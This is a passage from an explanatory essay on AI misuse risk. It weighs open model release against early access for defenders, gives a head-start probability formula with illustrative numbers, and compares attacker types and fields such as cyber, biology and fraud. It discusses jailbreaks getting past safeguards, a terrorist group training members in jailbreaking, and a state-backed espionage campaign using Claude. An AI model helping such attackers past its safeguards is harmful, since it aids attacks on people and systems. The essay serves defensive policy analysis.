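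Releasing the model openly would therefore help those defenders more often than the sophisticated attackers. But it would also help opportunists, people who would misuse a convenient tool but wouldn't go to much trouble to find one. Almost none of them would otherwise have a substitute. Commey does not conclude that open release is better, because harm from opportunists, or irreversible harm, could outweigh the benefit.

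A developer can instead give selected defenders early access and release the model more widely later. This gives them a head start only if they put their protections in place before the wider release and before attackers find a substitute. If all the waiting times follow the pattern Commey assumes, the probability of a head start is

*d*/(*d* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + *a*)*w*))

Here *d* is one divided by the average time defenders need, *a* is one divided by the average time attackers need, and *w* is the length of early access, with all times in years.

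Speeding up repairs can help defenders more than extending their early access. Suppose attackers need an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, as in Commey's example, and defenders need an average of six months to make repairs. Six months of early access would then give defenders a 52% chance of a head start. Doubling early access to a year would raise that chance only to 64%, because attackers might find a substitute while defenders were still working. If repairs took one month on average, six months of early access would give defenders a 93% chance.

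These rates are illustrative, not measured. The calculation leaves out leaks from the selected defenders and treats protection as a single event, though some organisations repair a flaw in hours and others take months. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to install repairs within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet. Many will find that hard, but good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen in the autumn's AI-assisted attacks.

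### Different fields and different attackers

The cost of misuse is likely to fall fastest in computer security. AI can do much of the work itself, software gives the attacker immediate feedback, and open-weight models are already good enough for many break-ins. But the benefits of delay are also clearest here, because attackers can't use a flaw on systems where someone has already fixed it.

Misuse may stay difficult for longer with biological weapons, because AI on a computer can't do the physical work and jailbreaks for biology have tended to take longer to find. But if safeguards fail, a correct answer could remain dangerous for decades, and there is no quick way to make people immune to a disease. The extra time helps mainly if governments and companies use it to control materials or improve medical defences.

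Making jailbreaks more expensive probably does very little to deter simple fraud. Writing a convincing message doesn't require a frontier model, so an attacker can use a weaker one with few safeguards. Anthropic's cyber classifiers aren't meant to cover fraud without malware, though the company may block some of it in other ways.

The effect also depends on who the attacker is:

| Attacker | How higher costs affect them | What could weaken the effect |
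|---|---|---|
| Curious or impulsive person | Often gives up after a refusal | A simple public jailbreak or an easy open-weight model |
| Criminal group | Compares the cost with the expected income | Cheap labour, resold access and shared jailbreaks |
| Extremist group | May lack the money or skill to continue | Training, or one skilled member who helps the others |
| State-backed group | Can usually afford the cost but may fear detection | A private model or a stolen one |

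These groups can get better at jailbreaking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack plans. Such training may let members get past safeguards that would have stopped them working alone.

State-backed groups have the most alternatives, but they don't always use them. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude even though Anthropic could see its requests, and Anthropic eventually banned its accounts. Claude may have been better than the alternatives, or just more convenient. The group's choice gave Anthropic a chance to discover the operation and warn its targets, which it would not have had if the group had run a model on its own computers.
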